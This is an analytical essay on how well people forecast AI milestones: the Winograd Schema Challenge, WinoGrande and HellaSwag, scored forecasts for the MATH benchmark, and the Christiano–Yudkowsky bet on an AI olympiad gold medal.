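Hector Levesque, a computer scientist in Toronto, proposed the challenge in 2011 as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince a judge that it is human. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern described it more fully the next year in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, with examples such as this:

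- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

In the first sentence "it" means the trophy, and in the second it means the suitcase. The tester picks one sentence from each pair at random and asks what the pronoun refers to. A program that ignores the changed word, for example by always choosing the first noun, gives the same answer to both sentences, so it scores 50% on average, the same as guessing.

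Levesque and his colleagues called the questions "Google-proof" because they thought access to a huge collection of text would not help much. They excluded pairs with obvious word associations, such as one asking whether a racecar or a school bus was going "fast". The test takes its name from an example by Terry Winograd, in which town councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" either feared or advocated violence. Levesque and his colleagues found it "wildly implausible" that a program could use statistical properties of those two verbs to switch its answer.

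They thought a program with explicitly written knowledge about space, time and people was most likely to win, but if statistical methods worked better, "so be it". But elsewhere in the paper they wrote that a system using statistics alone would not conform to the spirit of the test. They gave no date, and said only that the challenge was "far beyond the current state of the art".

### From guessing to 90%

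The only contest took place in New York in July 2016. The software company Nuance offered $25,000 for a program that scored at least 90% in two rounds. Because good schemas are hard to write, the first round used 60 pronoun problems taken mainly from books and articles. Some had more than two possible answers, so random guessing would have scored 44%.

The best score on the original input files at the first Winograd Schema Challenge was 48%, or 29 correct answers, where guessing would average 26. The winning team reached the usually quoted 58% only after the organisers had corrected unexpected punctuation in the files, according to their report, *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* by Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz. The contest also offered smaller prizes for scores above 65%, according to its website, Commonsense Reasoning, but nobody scored that high.

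In June 2018, Trinh and Le tried a different approach in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, using language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict words. Their program replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn ("because the trophy is too big", "because the suitcase is too big") and chose the version that the language model found more probable. It got 64% of the published schemas right. Trinh and Le said this indicated "a good grasp of commonsense knowledge", which was generous, since the program still got more than a third of the questions wrong.

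The biggest jump came the following year, when Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, further trained Facebook's language model RoBERTa on about 40,000 new questions of the same type. The scores in the table are for the 273 published sentences and come mostly from *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022).

| Date | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
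| 2016 | neural network that won the contest's first round | 52.8% |
| 2018 | rules combined with web searches | 57.1% |
| June 2018 | language models (Trinh and Le) | 63.7% |
| May 2019 | Google's language model BERT, with extra training | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa trained on WinoGrande | 90.1% |
| 2020 | OpenAI's GPT-3, without extra training | 88.3% |
| | humans, in two studies | 92.1% and 96.5% |

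Extrapolating the trend would have given dates that were too late. Between the contest and June 2018, the best score rose by about six points a year, a rate that would have taken it to 90% in early 2023. A second extrapolation in May 2019, using only the faster progress since Trinh and Le's paper, would have given early 2021. The best score actually reached 90% in November 2019.

Even specialists working with the newest models had little warning. In 2018, systems based on BERT did no better on WNLI, a reworded version of the test, than a program that always gives the most common answer. In June 2019, a team using RoBERTa scored 89%.

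### The few forecasts with dates

Charles Ortiz, one of the contest's organisers, gave the clearest dated forecast in an interview with IEEE Spectrum a few weeks after the 2016 contest. The next contest was due in February 2018, and he said, "I don't think by the next one anybody is going to pass." He was right about the technology, since no published system was near 90% by then. But his forecast covered only 19 months and didn't address how long the test would last after that. RoBERTa reached 90% on the published schemas 21 months after February 2018.

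Forecasters on Metaculus tried to predict the scores, but poor resolution criteria spoiled both of the main questions. Metaculus' *2018 Winograd Schema AI challenge* (2016) asked whether the 2018 contest would show significant progress, and 72 forecasters put the chance at 33%. The 2018 contest never took place. The organisers' web page, *The Winograd Schema Challenge* by Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, reports that the contest ran only once and that the sponsor has withdrawn. Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous, so the forecast can't be scored.

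A second question, *What will be the best score* (Anthony, 2018), opened in June 2018, asked about the 2019/2020 contest, and ended the same way. Its final median forecast on Metaculus was 88.7%, and the middle half of the forecast ranged from about 82% to 93%. The median was close to RoBERTa's 90.1%, but it is little evidence of what anyone foresaw in 2018, because the question stayed open until May 2020, six months after that result.

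### "Not by this method" and "never"

In *Is there a 'Simple' Machine Learning Method for Commonsense Reasoning?*, Walid S. (2018) replied to Trinh and Le that data-driven approaches "cannot be considered as serious models" of the reasoning needed to understand language. Thirteen months later, a data-driven model scored 90% on the test that Trinh and Le had used. This would refute a claim that such methods could not get a high score, but no score could settle whether they are serious models of reasoning.

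Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a more testable claim in a podcast interview in January 2022. He said that an object on a table moves when you push the table, but that no text explains this, so a model trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn it. By the end of that year, ChatGPT, whose underlying model had learned from text, could answer questions like this. LeCun's own example was public by then and could have been in the training data, so a fair test needs new examples, which later models also handle well.

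Anyone can check a forecast such as Ortiz's once its deadline passes. A single success refutes a claim that a method will never work, but such a claim has no deadline, so we can't tell from it when its author expected the problem to be solved. LeCun thought machines should learn about the physical world from video, and Levesque and his co-authors hoped for programs with explicit knowledge. Either could have expected machines to have common sense within ten years and still have been wrong about language models.

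People who claim that experts thought AI achievements were decades away often quote statements about methods as if they were about dates. The 2012 book that dismissed reinforcement learning for Go is a similar case. Such statements are good evidence that experts misjudged a technique, but they can't show that forecasts were wrong by decades.

### The critics who expected the test to fall

Several people warned early that a program might pass without having common sense. On 5 February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter emailed Davis that the challenge would attract "very smart engineering types", who would look for "clever tricks" to solve one narrow kind of problem. He thought they would succeed "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever".

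Kocijan and colleagues published this email only after the test had been beaten, and they may have chosen it because it had proved right. But it is a forecast made at the time, with an exact date. They also report a conversation, recalled later, in which the language researcher Eduard Hovy told Morgenstern in April 2011 that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve the challenge. Hovy's prediction fits what happened, since Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the system that scored 72.5%.

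None of these critics gave a date in the passages that Kocijan and his co-authors quote. Hofstadter was only partly right about how programs would beat the test. Most of the 2016 entrants did roughly what he feared and gave their programs only the knowledge needed for the published examples, but those programs scored no better than chance on new ones. GPT-3's method was brute force, but it wasn't a trick devised for this test, and it scored 88% without any training aimed at pronouns.

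### Tests built to last longer

Once language models began to do well, researchers wrote new tests that were meant to be hard for them. In August 2018, Zellers, Bisk and colleagues published *SWAG*, a set of 113,000 questions. Each describes a moment in a video and offers four ways it might continue. In one, a woman sits down at a piano on stage, and the right answer is that she nervously sets her fingers on the keys.

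They made the wrong answers hard to spot as follows:

1. A language model wrote 1,023 false endings for each description.
2. A group of simpler programs tried to tell the false endings from the real one by style alone, using clues such as length and choice of words.
3. The researchers replaced the false endings that these programs spotted easily with harder ones, and repeated the process until the programs did little better than chance.
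4. People checked the results and removed endings that were nonsense or fitted too well.

Humans scored 88% on the finished SWAG test, and the best existing models scored less than 60%. Zellers and colleagues recommended the filtering method for future tests, "ensuring that they serve as reliable benchmarks". They did not say how long SWAG itself would remain reliable. BERT scored about 86% in October 2018, two months after the paper was published.

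In the paper, a set of questions is "adversarial" only with respect to a particular family of models, which helps explain why the protection was so brief. The filter replaced false endings that models from before BERT could spot by style, but a better model might still spot the ones that remained.

*HellaSwag* (May 2019) repeated the exercise with stronger models writing and filtering the false endings. Humans scored about 95% and the best models under 48%. This time the paper called for a succession of tests that "adversarially co-evolve with evolving state-of-the-art models", rather than promising a lasting benchmark.

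WinoGrande followed in July. Sakaguchi and his co-authors paid online workers to write pairs of sentences like Levesque's, and other workers checked them. The team then used RoBERTa to turn each question into a list of numbers, and trained 64 simple classifiers on random samples. The team removed any question that the classifiers usually got right from these numbers alone. On the 12,282 questions that remained, people scored 94% and RoBERTa scored 79.1%.

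Sakaguchi and colleagues did not expect the benchmark to last indefinitely either. They contrasted it with the "static" tests of the past, which researchers had built "to work on for many years to come", and argued that AI now needed tests that changed with the models. They also made something close to a forecast when they extended the curve of RoBERTa's score against the number of training questions. They estimated that the models of the time would need over 118,000 questions to match humans, nearly three times the number available.

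Nobody collected those questions, because better models made them unnecessary. In 2020 a larger model trained on WinoGrande alone scored 84.6% on it. In 2021 a system called UNICORN, which was also trained on other commonsense tests, scored 91.3% on WinoGrande and about 94% on HellaSwag. Models thus came within a few points of the human score on both tests in about two years.

The original Winograd test lasted more than eight years from its proposal, but this doesn't mean it was harder. For most of that time, there were no large language models to try on it. RoBERTa scored 90% only seventeen months after Trinh and Le's first attempt with such models.

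### Did a high score show common sense?

By 2022, two of the three people who wrote the 2012 paper, Davis and Morgenstern, had changed their minds. They co-wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, which calls a good score "a weak and unconvincing proof of commonsense reasoning ability". The test may have been a poor measure whose faults the scores exposed, or its makers may have changed their criterion because they didn't like the result.

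The test has some clear faults, but not all of them explain much of RoBERTa's score. An earlier study found that word associations gave away the answer in 37 of the 273 sentences. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired, and "repaired" is associated much more with roofs than with trees. But a program that got all 37 right and guessed on the rest would score only about 57%. Even if RoBERTa got all 37 right through word associations, it still got at least 88% of the others right.

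Another possible explanation is that the models' training data included the answers, since the sentences had been online for years. This could have helped GPT-3, which was trained on a large part of the web. It doesn't easily explain the 89% on WNLI, whose test questions came from a previously unpublished collection.

Experiments that changed the questions are more damaging. Kocijan and colleagues cite work by Elazar and others, who found that scores fell significantly when they tightened the scoring and controlled for clues in the data and for knowledge picked up in training. That work covered models specially trained on such questions, so it didn't test success without that training, such as GPT-3's. Models that chose the right noun also often failed to pick the correct explanation for their choice.

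WinoGrande seems to supply further evidence. A version of RoBERTa trained on an older set of pronoun questions scored 83% on the original schemas but only 59% on WinoGrande. However, the filter had used RoBERTa to decide which questions to remove, so RoBERTa's low score was partly a result of the filtering. Some of the remaining questions were also bad. In one, a waiter could not cover round tables with square tablecloths, and the solver must choose whether the tables or the tablecloths "were square".

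The complaint about measurement is therefore fair, and Hofstadter made it before anyone could know the result, so he can't be accused of changing his standard afterward.

The organisers changed their criterion. In 2012 Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern wrote that the strongest form of their claim would be that anything answering such questions correctly was very probably "thinking in the full-bodied sense we usually reserve for people". They preferred the weaker claim that it would be showing behaviour we would call thinking in a person. Before the 2016 contest, Morgenstern, Davis and Ortiz, in *Planning, Executing, and Evaluating the Winograd Schema Challenge*, expected that a program with the knowledge to do well "should be capable of supporting a wide range of commonsense reasoning". Ortiz told IEEE Spectrum that a convincing winner would have "demonstrated a significant amount of commonsense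 knowledge", although in 2013 he had been among those who suggested asking programs to explain their answers.

Davis, Morgenstern and their co-authors admitted the change, writing that the success of language models was "in contrast to our expectations and predictions" and that they had been wrong to assume that a machine would need common sense to do the things people use it for. Their 2012 remark about the spirit of the test shows that they had some doubts from the start, but they did not account for those doubts when they set the pass mark.

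Old forecasts are best scored against the pass mark that people wrote down beforehand, though even that isn't entirely simple. The contest required 90% on both ordinary pronoun problems and unpublished schemas. The version of RoBERTa that scored 90.1% on the published schemas got 87.5% on the ordinary problems, and another 2019 system that got 90% on the ordinary problems got only 75% on the schemas. Strictly, then, neither would have won the prize, which was no longer on offer. There is no agreed date for AI achieving common sense, but November 2019 is a good date for it reaching about 90% on Winograd schemas.

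*Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) points out that a stricter test, which asked programs to explain their answers in their own words, would introduce ambiguity and be harder to score. Kocijan and his co-authors concede that if they had required explanations, they would probably now be writing about how hard the explanations were to judge.

### Newer models

General-purpose models score lower on WinoGrande than UNICORN did, largely because they weren't trained, as it was, on tens of thousands of the test's questions. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists scores of 87.5% for GPT-4 (2023) and 83.7% for Google's much smaller Gemma 2 (2024). *WinoWhat* also paraphrased the questions, and every model it tested did worse on the new wording. Memorised questions explained little of the drop, so some of these models' success must have depended on how the sentences were phrased.

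By 2025, developers had largely stopped announcing WinoGrande and HellaSwag scores for their best models, so few figures exist for models from 2025 and 2026. The remaining errors would be hard to interpret anyway, because people score only 94% on WinoGrande and some of its questions have no sensible answer.

Kocijan and his co-authors suggested longer tasks instead, such as reading a whole document and answering open questions about it. Metaculus forecasters have since given a 99.8% chance that AI will be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions about it before 2030.

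## Competition problems in the MATH benchmark: four years of scored forecasts

Hardly anyone had forecast when AI would succeed at the commonsense tests, but forecasters predicted scores on the MATH benchmark within months of its release in March 2021. They gave probabilities across the whole range of possible scores, and the organiser published comparisons with the actual results in 2022 and 2023, which makes MATH the best-documented surprise in AI. The best score in June 2022 was four times what the forecasters had expected, and it came about three years earlier than they had predicted.

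### A benchmark meant to resist bigger models

In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues collected 12,500 problems from American school mathematics contests. In one of the easier problems, Tom has six marbles, three of them identical, and the solver must count the different pairs he could pick. A program marks only the final answer, so nobody has to read the working.

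The problems are hard for people too. Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 of them to each of six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. One student who disliked mathematics solved 8, while a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18 and missed the other two because of arithmetic slips.

The best language model scored 6.9%. To estimate how much a bigger model would help, Hendrycks and colleagues looked at how scores rose with the number of parameters, the values that a model adjusts during training. Two of their results are enough to reproduce the calculation:

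1. A model with 0.1 billion parameters scored 5.4%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 6.9%. Making the model 15 times as large therefore added 1.5 points, or about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase.
2. Getting from 6.9% to 40% takes another 33 points, which at that rate means about 26 more tenfold increases.
3. The model would then need around 10³⁵ parameters. GPT-3, one of the largest models of the time, had about 10¹¹.

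They concluded that larger versions of existing models would not solve the benchmark "in the foreseeable future" and that researchers would need new algorithms.

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* also reported that models scored worse when they wrote out a solution before giving the answer. Readers in 2021 therefore had good reason to doubt this method, which succeeded a year later.

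### The contest and its first forecasts

Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley computer scientist who had helped create MATH, commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. He announced the first ones in *Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting* (Bounded Regret, 18 August 2021). Two of the six questions were about geopolitics. For each of the other four, forecasters predicted the best score on a benchmark on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize fund covering all four years.

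Besides MATH, the benchmarks were MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects; Something Something v2, which tests whether a program can recognise what is happening in a video; and a version of the image test CIFAR-10 with pictures altered slightly to fool the program. Researchers call such pictures adversarial, and they call a program robust if it still classifies them correctly.

For MATH, the forecasters' central estimates were 12.7% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt, one of the people who knew the benchmark best, expected slower progress. Ten months before the first deadline, he wrote that he wasn't sure his own range for 2025 would have reached 50%, and that continuing the forecasters' trend to 80% by about 2028 seemed "wild".

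### Minerva and the first deadline

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 with adversarial images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU were both above the forecasters' 90% credible intervals. If the intervals left 5% at each end, the forecasters had given each result a chance of less than 5%, or a surprisal of more than 4.3 bits. With four independent and well-calibrated forecasts, two or more results should fall outside such intervals only about 5% of the time. These forecasts were not independent, because better language models raise scores on both MATH and MMLU, but the error on MATH was still very large. People who cite the contest as proof that AI always beats expectations tend to omit that progress on adversarial images was slower than forecast.

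The MATH result came from Google's Minerva, which Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) described in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* on the day of the deadline. They started with PaLM, an existing Google language model, and trained it further on scientific papers and mathematical web pages, keeping the formulas intact. Minerva then wrote 64 solutions to each problem, and the team took the most common final answer as Minerva's answer. This helps because there are many ways to get a problem wrong, so wrong answers usually differ from one another.

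| System | Score on MATH |
|---|---|
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 8.8% |
| the same model after mathematical training (Minerva), one attempt | 33.6% |
| Minerva, most common of 64 answers | 50.3% |

PaLM had 360 times as many parameters as the model that scored 6.9% in 2021, but scored only two points more. The 2021 trend would have given about 10%. The comparison is rough because the two models were trained differently, but Hendrycks and colleagues seem to have been right that size alone would achieve little. They were also right that progress would take new methods. But neither they nor the forecasters foresaw how soon fairly simple methods would work. Even the smallest Minerva, with about a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters, scored 14.1% with one attempt per problem, already more than the forecast.

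Minerva's score doesn't seem to have come from memorised answers. Lewkowycz and colleagues took 100 problems that a mid-sized version had solved with unusual confidence, searched for them in the mathematical web pages in its training data, and found none. Changing the wording or the numbers in 20 other problems made no consistent difference. They also read a sample of that version's correct answers and estimated that about 8% rested on faulty reasoning, rising to 30% for the hardest problems. Excluding such answers would lower the score somewhat, but it would still be far above 12.7%.

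Lewkowycz and colleagues listed the best previously published score as 6.9%, the same as in 2021. If Google had published its result a day later, the official score might have been 6.9%, and the forecasters would have looked too optimistic. But their forecast for June 2023 was 21%, so a year later they would have looked too pessimistic anyway. Lewkowycz and colleagues also tested davinci-002, a model that OpenAI already offered to the public, and it scored 19.1%. This means a system that could beat the forecast was available before the deadline, but nobody had published its score.

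Minerva scored 50.3% earlier than the contestants had expected. They had forecast 31% for June 2024 and 52% for June 2025, so they expected a score of 50.3% in about May or June 2025.

### Whether anyone else would have done better

Steinhardt argued after the first year that AI researchers would probably have done worse than the contestants. He had no dated forecasts from researchers, so he relied on indirect evidence. He had thought the contest's forecasts predicted fast progress on MATH, and he believed he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues. Some of his students thought he expected much faster progress. At least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because its problems were so far beyond what models could do.

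This is reasonable evidence about the mood among researchers, but Grey and Segerie present it as an established result. They introduce the contest by claiming that "experts dramatically underestimated progress", although the contestants were professional forecasters. They also say that experts did "even more" badly than the forecasters, but nobody had scored any experts' forecasts in that first year. Steinhardt's written reaction of August 2021 comes closest to an expert forecast, but he hadn't given a probability.

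The contestants may not have tried very hard. Between 60 and 70 people competed on each benchmark, for an average reward of about $20 per person for each year's forecast. Hypermind's interface also limited how wide a distribution could be, which could have made the contestants look more confident than they were.

Eli Lifland, a contestant with an excellent record on other platforms, complained about this limit in the notes he made while forecasting MMLU. After the results came out, he guessed there was a 40% chance that a more flexible interface would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval. He had not reached the limit on MATH, and he thought it 90% likely that even with a more flexible interface, Minerva's score would have been above his 95th percentile, the score he gave only a 5% chance of being exceeded.

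A separate team of forecasters had better pay and better software, which avoided both problems, but they didn't anticipate Minerva's result either. Steinhardt had paid the team, Samotsvety, about $2,500 to predict the best MATH score in 2026. Its members had a strong record and a particular interest in AI, and their software accepted a distribution of any shape. Minerva's 50.3% was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast, so they had given roughly a 25% chance to a score at least that high in 2026. They can't consistently have given a higher chance to its happening by 2022, so the surprisal was at least 2 bits and probably much more. Lifland belonged to Samotsvety, so his forecast and the team's may not be independent evidence.

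In *Personal forecasting retrospective* (2022), Lifland named two mistakes that affected his forecasts for both MATH and MMLU, along with a few specific to MATH. He underestimated the easy improvements that researchers would find after GPT-3 drew so many of them to language models. He also paid too little attention to how fast scores on new language tests usually rise. On the SuperGLUE tests, for example, models passed the human score in about a year and a half. Forecasters in 2021 could also have looked at SWAG, a commonsense test on which BERT came close to the human score within two months.

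The AI researcher Owain Evans added the example of LAMBADA, a test of predicting missing words, where the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. He thought forecasters should have given even a score of 80% on MATH more than a 5% chance, but admitted that he had the benefit of hindsight. Lifland's error was not unusual, since he finished 70th out of 146 in the contest.

### The second year

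On 17 July 2022, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023, after his research group spent one meeting on the exercise. He published them with his reasons in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, so that people could later check whether he had been right for the right reasons.

This time the results were unsurprising by Steinhardt's forecasts. GPT-4 scored 69.6% on MATH after further training by an OpenAI team, and 86.4% on MMLU without that training. The MATH result was at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. Metaculus forecasters had given similar distributions at the same time, but with slightly higher scores.

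He had also identified most of the sources of the improvement on MATH, although he forgot that newer models would be trained on more data as well as being larger. His forecast was better in this respect than Feng-hsiung Hsu's forecast for Go, which got the date right but the method wrong.

Steinhardt (2023), in *AI Forecasting*, then ranked the groups. He put Metaculus first, marginally ahead of himself, followed by the XPT's domain experts, its superforecasters, and finally Hypermind's contestants.

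Hypermind's ranking was due to its MMLU forecast. GPT-4 scored far above the contestants' range, even though they could revise their forecasts until mid-August and could read Steinhardt's reasoning first. He had warned in July that their median of 72.5% looked too low, because just combining the strengths of two existing models should give 74.2%. The contestants did well on MATH, where their range was narrower than his and still contained the result. Scoring rules reward a narrow range that contains the result, but the penalty for a narrow range that misses is much larger than the reward.

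The XPT's place was more tentative, because its participants had forecast scores for 2024, not 2023. Steinhardt used Metaculus's August 2023 forecast in place of the 2024 results, which were not yet known. A score should exceed a well-calibrated forecaster's 95th percentile 5% of the time. The table gives the chance, according to the Metaculus forecast, that the 2024 score would exceed the XPT's 95th percentile.

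| Forecaster | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | 7% | not given |
| XPT domain experts | 15% | 30% |
| XPT superforecasters | 25% | 50% |

Steinhardt and the domain experts had almost the same median forecast for MATH in 2024, about 80%, but he gave more probability to very high scores than they did. He attributed this to having practised calibration.

The ranking is based on two benchmarks, and Steinhardt was both a competitor and the judge. Still, it raised his opinion of experts, who had now done better than the generalists. He had previously judged them by informal conversations, whereas the XPT asked for formal probabilities and rewarded accuracy. He thought the experts improved partly because they put in more effort, and that those who volunteer for tournaments may also be better forecasters than other experts. If he was right about effort, the offhand remarks that journalists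 quote after a milestone may make experts look worse at forecasting than they are.

The results also depended on the resolution criteria. The OpenAI team that scored 69.6% had scored about ten points higher when a second model picked the best solutions, but the team had trained that model on data the rules did not allow. In August 2023, other researchers reported 84.3% with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs. That would not have counted either, because the questions assumed no calculator use. A forecaster who judged the technology correctly but ignored the rules could have been wrong by 10 or 15 points.

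### The XPT's forecasts

The XPT ran from June to October 2022, so Minerva appeared while it was under way. The organisers wanted to find out whether people who disagreed about long-term risks could persuade one another, and they rewarded good arguments as well as accurate forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how it worked:

1. Each participant made forecasts alone.
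2. Superforecasters discussed the questions in groups with other superforecasters, and domain experts with other domain experts. They could then revise their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, who debated the questions again and made new individual forecasts.

Participants typically spent dozens of hours on this, far more than $20 would have bought from Hypermind's contestants.

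News of Minerva seems to have spread through the discussions. In the first stage, around July, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, less than five points above what Minerva had already scored. They later raised their forecasts a great deal, and at least one participant cited the outcome of Steinhardt's first year as a warning against underestimating progress. The domain experts had started with higher forecasts, perhaps because they had heard about Minerva sooner.

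In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported the probability each group had given to the actual results on three benchmarks. The third, QuALITY, consists of multiple-choice questions about long texts.

| Benchmark | Domain experts | Surprisal | Superforecasters | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 2.2 bits | 9.3% | 3.4 bits |
| MMLU | 25% | 2.0 bits | 7.2% | 3.8 bits |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 1.2 bits | 20.1% | 2.3 bits |

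Each percentage in the table has to be the probability of a range of scores, because a test score can take hundreds of values and even an excellent forecaster gives a tiny probability to any exact one. The most natural range is every score at least as high as the actual one. An event such as an olympiad gold medal doesn't need a range, because it either happens or doesn't.

On that reading, 50% means the result equalled the forecaster's median, so 43.5% is a nearly perfect forecast. Well-calibrated forecasters would sometimes give 90% and sometimes 10%, and average 50% over many questions. Their average surprisal would be about 1.4 bits per question, or 4.3 bits over three questions. The experts' total was 5.4 bits and the superforecasters' was 9.5.

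If the three results were independent, well-calibrated forecasters would have a total as high as the experts' about 28% of the time and as high as the superforecasters' about 4% of the time. But one good new model can raise the scores on all three benchmarks, so the results were not independent, and the 4% overstates the case against the superforecasters. Both groups expected too little progress. The experts' forecasts were only slightly worse than good forecasters could expect from bad luck, but the superforecasters' were probably too low.

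The olympiad gold medal, forecast in the same tournament, surprised both groups more than any of these benchmarks did. The experts had an advantage only on AI questions. Over all 38 questions with known outcomes, the institute found superforecasters almost exactly as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields.

### Why the first year went so badly

In 2021, forecasters had only one set of published MATH scores, all below 7%. Chess ratings and CASP scores covered several years, so forecasters could extrapolate from them. The MATH paper showed scores rising with model size rather than over time, and that trend implied almost no progress.

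The paper's experiment with written-out solutions was also misleading. After Minerva, it was clear that writing out the working helped, and Steinhardt could list specific improvements and estimate how many points each might add.

Practice and wider intervals also helped. Hypermind's contestants had the same new information as everyone else in the summer of 2022, but their MMLU forecasts were still far off. According to Steinhardt's *Forecasting AI (Overview)*, they kept underestimating progress in the second year, while Metaculus did better.

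The second year was also easier to forecast. The odds that the best system would solve a given problem rose nearly fourteenfold between 2021 and June 2022, from about 1:13 to roughly even, but only another 2.3 times by June 2023. Steinhardt and the Metaculus forecasters therefore did well in a year without a jump as large as Minerva's, which is weak evidence that they would have foreseen one.

After that there was little room left for surprises. The best score before 2025 was 94.8%, according to Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021). Hypermind's contestants had originally forecast 52% for June 2025. The final Metaculus median, 95.05%, was almost exactly right, but the question stayed open until the last day, when forecasters could look up the score.

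## Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad: odds from 2021 to 2025

The MATH benchmark grades only final answers, but contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) have to write complete proofs. In July 2025, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of that year's six problems, just enough for a gold medal. People had been publicly estimating the probability of this result since 2021, and their estimates ranged from 2.3% to 91%.

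### Six problems and a moving threshold

Each country sends up to six school students. On each of two days, they have four and a half hours to solve three problems. Graders mark each solution out of 7, so a perfect score is 42. A correct answer without a proof earns at most 1 point, as Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explained shortly before the 2025 contest. Each day usually has an easy, a medium and a hard problem, in that order, so problems 3 and 6 tend to be the hardest.

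Roughly the top 8% of contestants win gold, so the score needed depends on how well the students do. Four complete solutions were enough in three of the ten contests before 2025, and the other seven required five. This makes it difficult to forecast whether a machine will reach gold, because problems that students find hard may be easy for a program, or the reverse.

In 2025 the gold threshold was 35 points. OpenAI and DeepMind both scored exactly that, according to *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026).

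### Christiano's 8% and Yudkowsky's 16%

In November 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano were looking for a question on which their views of AI led to different predictions, and they settled on the IMO. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had competed in the 2008 olympiad. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records his probability that AI would win gold by 2025 as 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%.

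They took most of their terms from the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposed contest for AI systems. Developers had to build the system before the olympiad it attempted, and it had to work within the students' time limits. It could succeed in any year from 2022 to 2025. The Grand Challenge also required developers to release the system as open source before the first day of the olympiad. Yudkowsky called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and forecast only that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025.

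In a 2025 comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market about the bet, Christiano explained how he would judge the result. He would accept proofs in ordinary language or in a formal language that a computer can check, but would give no partial credit. A company could not make a hundred attempts and report the best one. He said he would probably have given 10% instead of 8% if AI companies had been allowed until the end of 2025 to attempt that year's problems.

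Christiano also wrote down in advance how losing would change his mind. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. That change, from odds of 1:3 to 2:3, implies he thought a gold medal was about twice as likely if transformative AI was coming by 2040 as if it wasn't. He would also raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very sudden rise in AI's abilities, from 30% to about 50%, and give Yudkowsky one bit of "epistemic credit".

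The one bit comes from the ratio between their forecasts. Suppose you trust the two men equally, at odds of 1:1. When the outcome is known, you multiply each side by the probability that person gave to it:

- If AI wins gold, the odds become 0.16 : 0.08, or 2:1 in Yudkowsky's favour. Since log₂(2) = 1, he gains one bit.
- If AI doesn't win gold, they become 0.84 : 0.92, or about 1:1.1. Since log₂(1.1) is about 0.13, Christiano gains roughly an eighth of a bit.

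Christiano originally wrote that if AI won gold, people who had given the two men equal weight should then give Yudkowsky twice as much. A commenter objected that this was far too much to infer from one question that neither man had studied closely. Christiano largely agreed and moved the advice to a footnote.

Christiano at first thought gold by 2025 was out of reach, but he raised his estimate to 8% within the week after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. He later called his first reaction "a classic case of overestimating difficulty for tasks in your domain". He also pointed out that Yudkowsky had picked the olympiad from among many topics because they disagreed about it most. The bet was therefore on a question where Christiano was likely to be wrong.

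Some readers thought 8% was still too low. One, who had served on the jury of a similar contest, the Romanian Master of Mathematics, argued that programs could probably already solve most geometry problems, and that juries don't reject a problem because a computer could solve it by brute force. He thought a specialised program might have scored 35 points in 2015 without being able to make any progress on the hardest problem. Christiano, for similar reasons, thought an AI was more likely to win gold than to solve the hardest problem, which he put at 4%. An AI would have four contests to try, and the problems in one of them might suit it.

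Nobody had polled AI researchers. One commenter believed that most people working in deep learning would put the odds even higher than 16%, while Christiano guessed that most academics in AI would agree with him.

### The odds from 2022 to 2025

The market on the bet opened on Manifold, where people trade with play money, soon after Christiano's post appeared. One early trader sold shares until the price fell from 58% to 40%, and remarked that he would probably have to lock up his money for years. He still thought 40% was too high, so these early prices are weak evidence of what anyone believed.

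The XPT's forecasts, made later in 2022, are much better evidence. Its domain experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of gold by 2025, almost the same as Christiano's estimate, and its superforecasters gave 2.3%. Across the olympiad and the three benchmarks that the Forecasting Research Institute reported on, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

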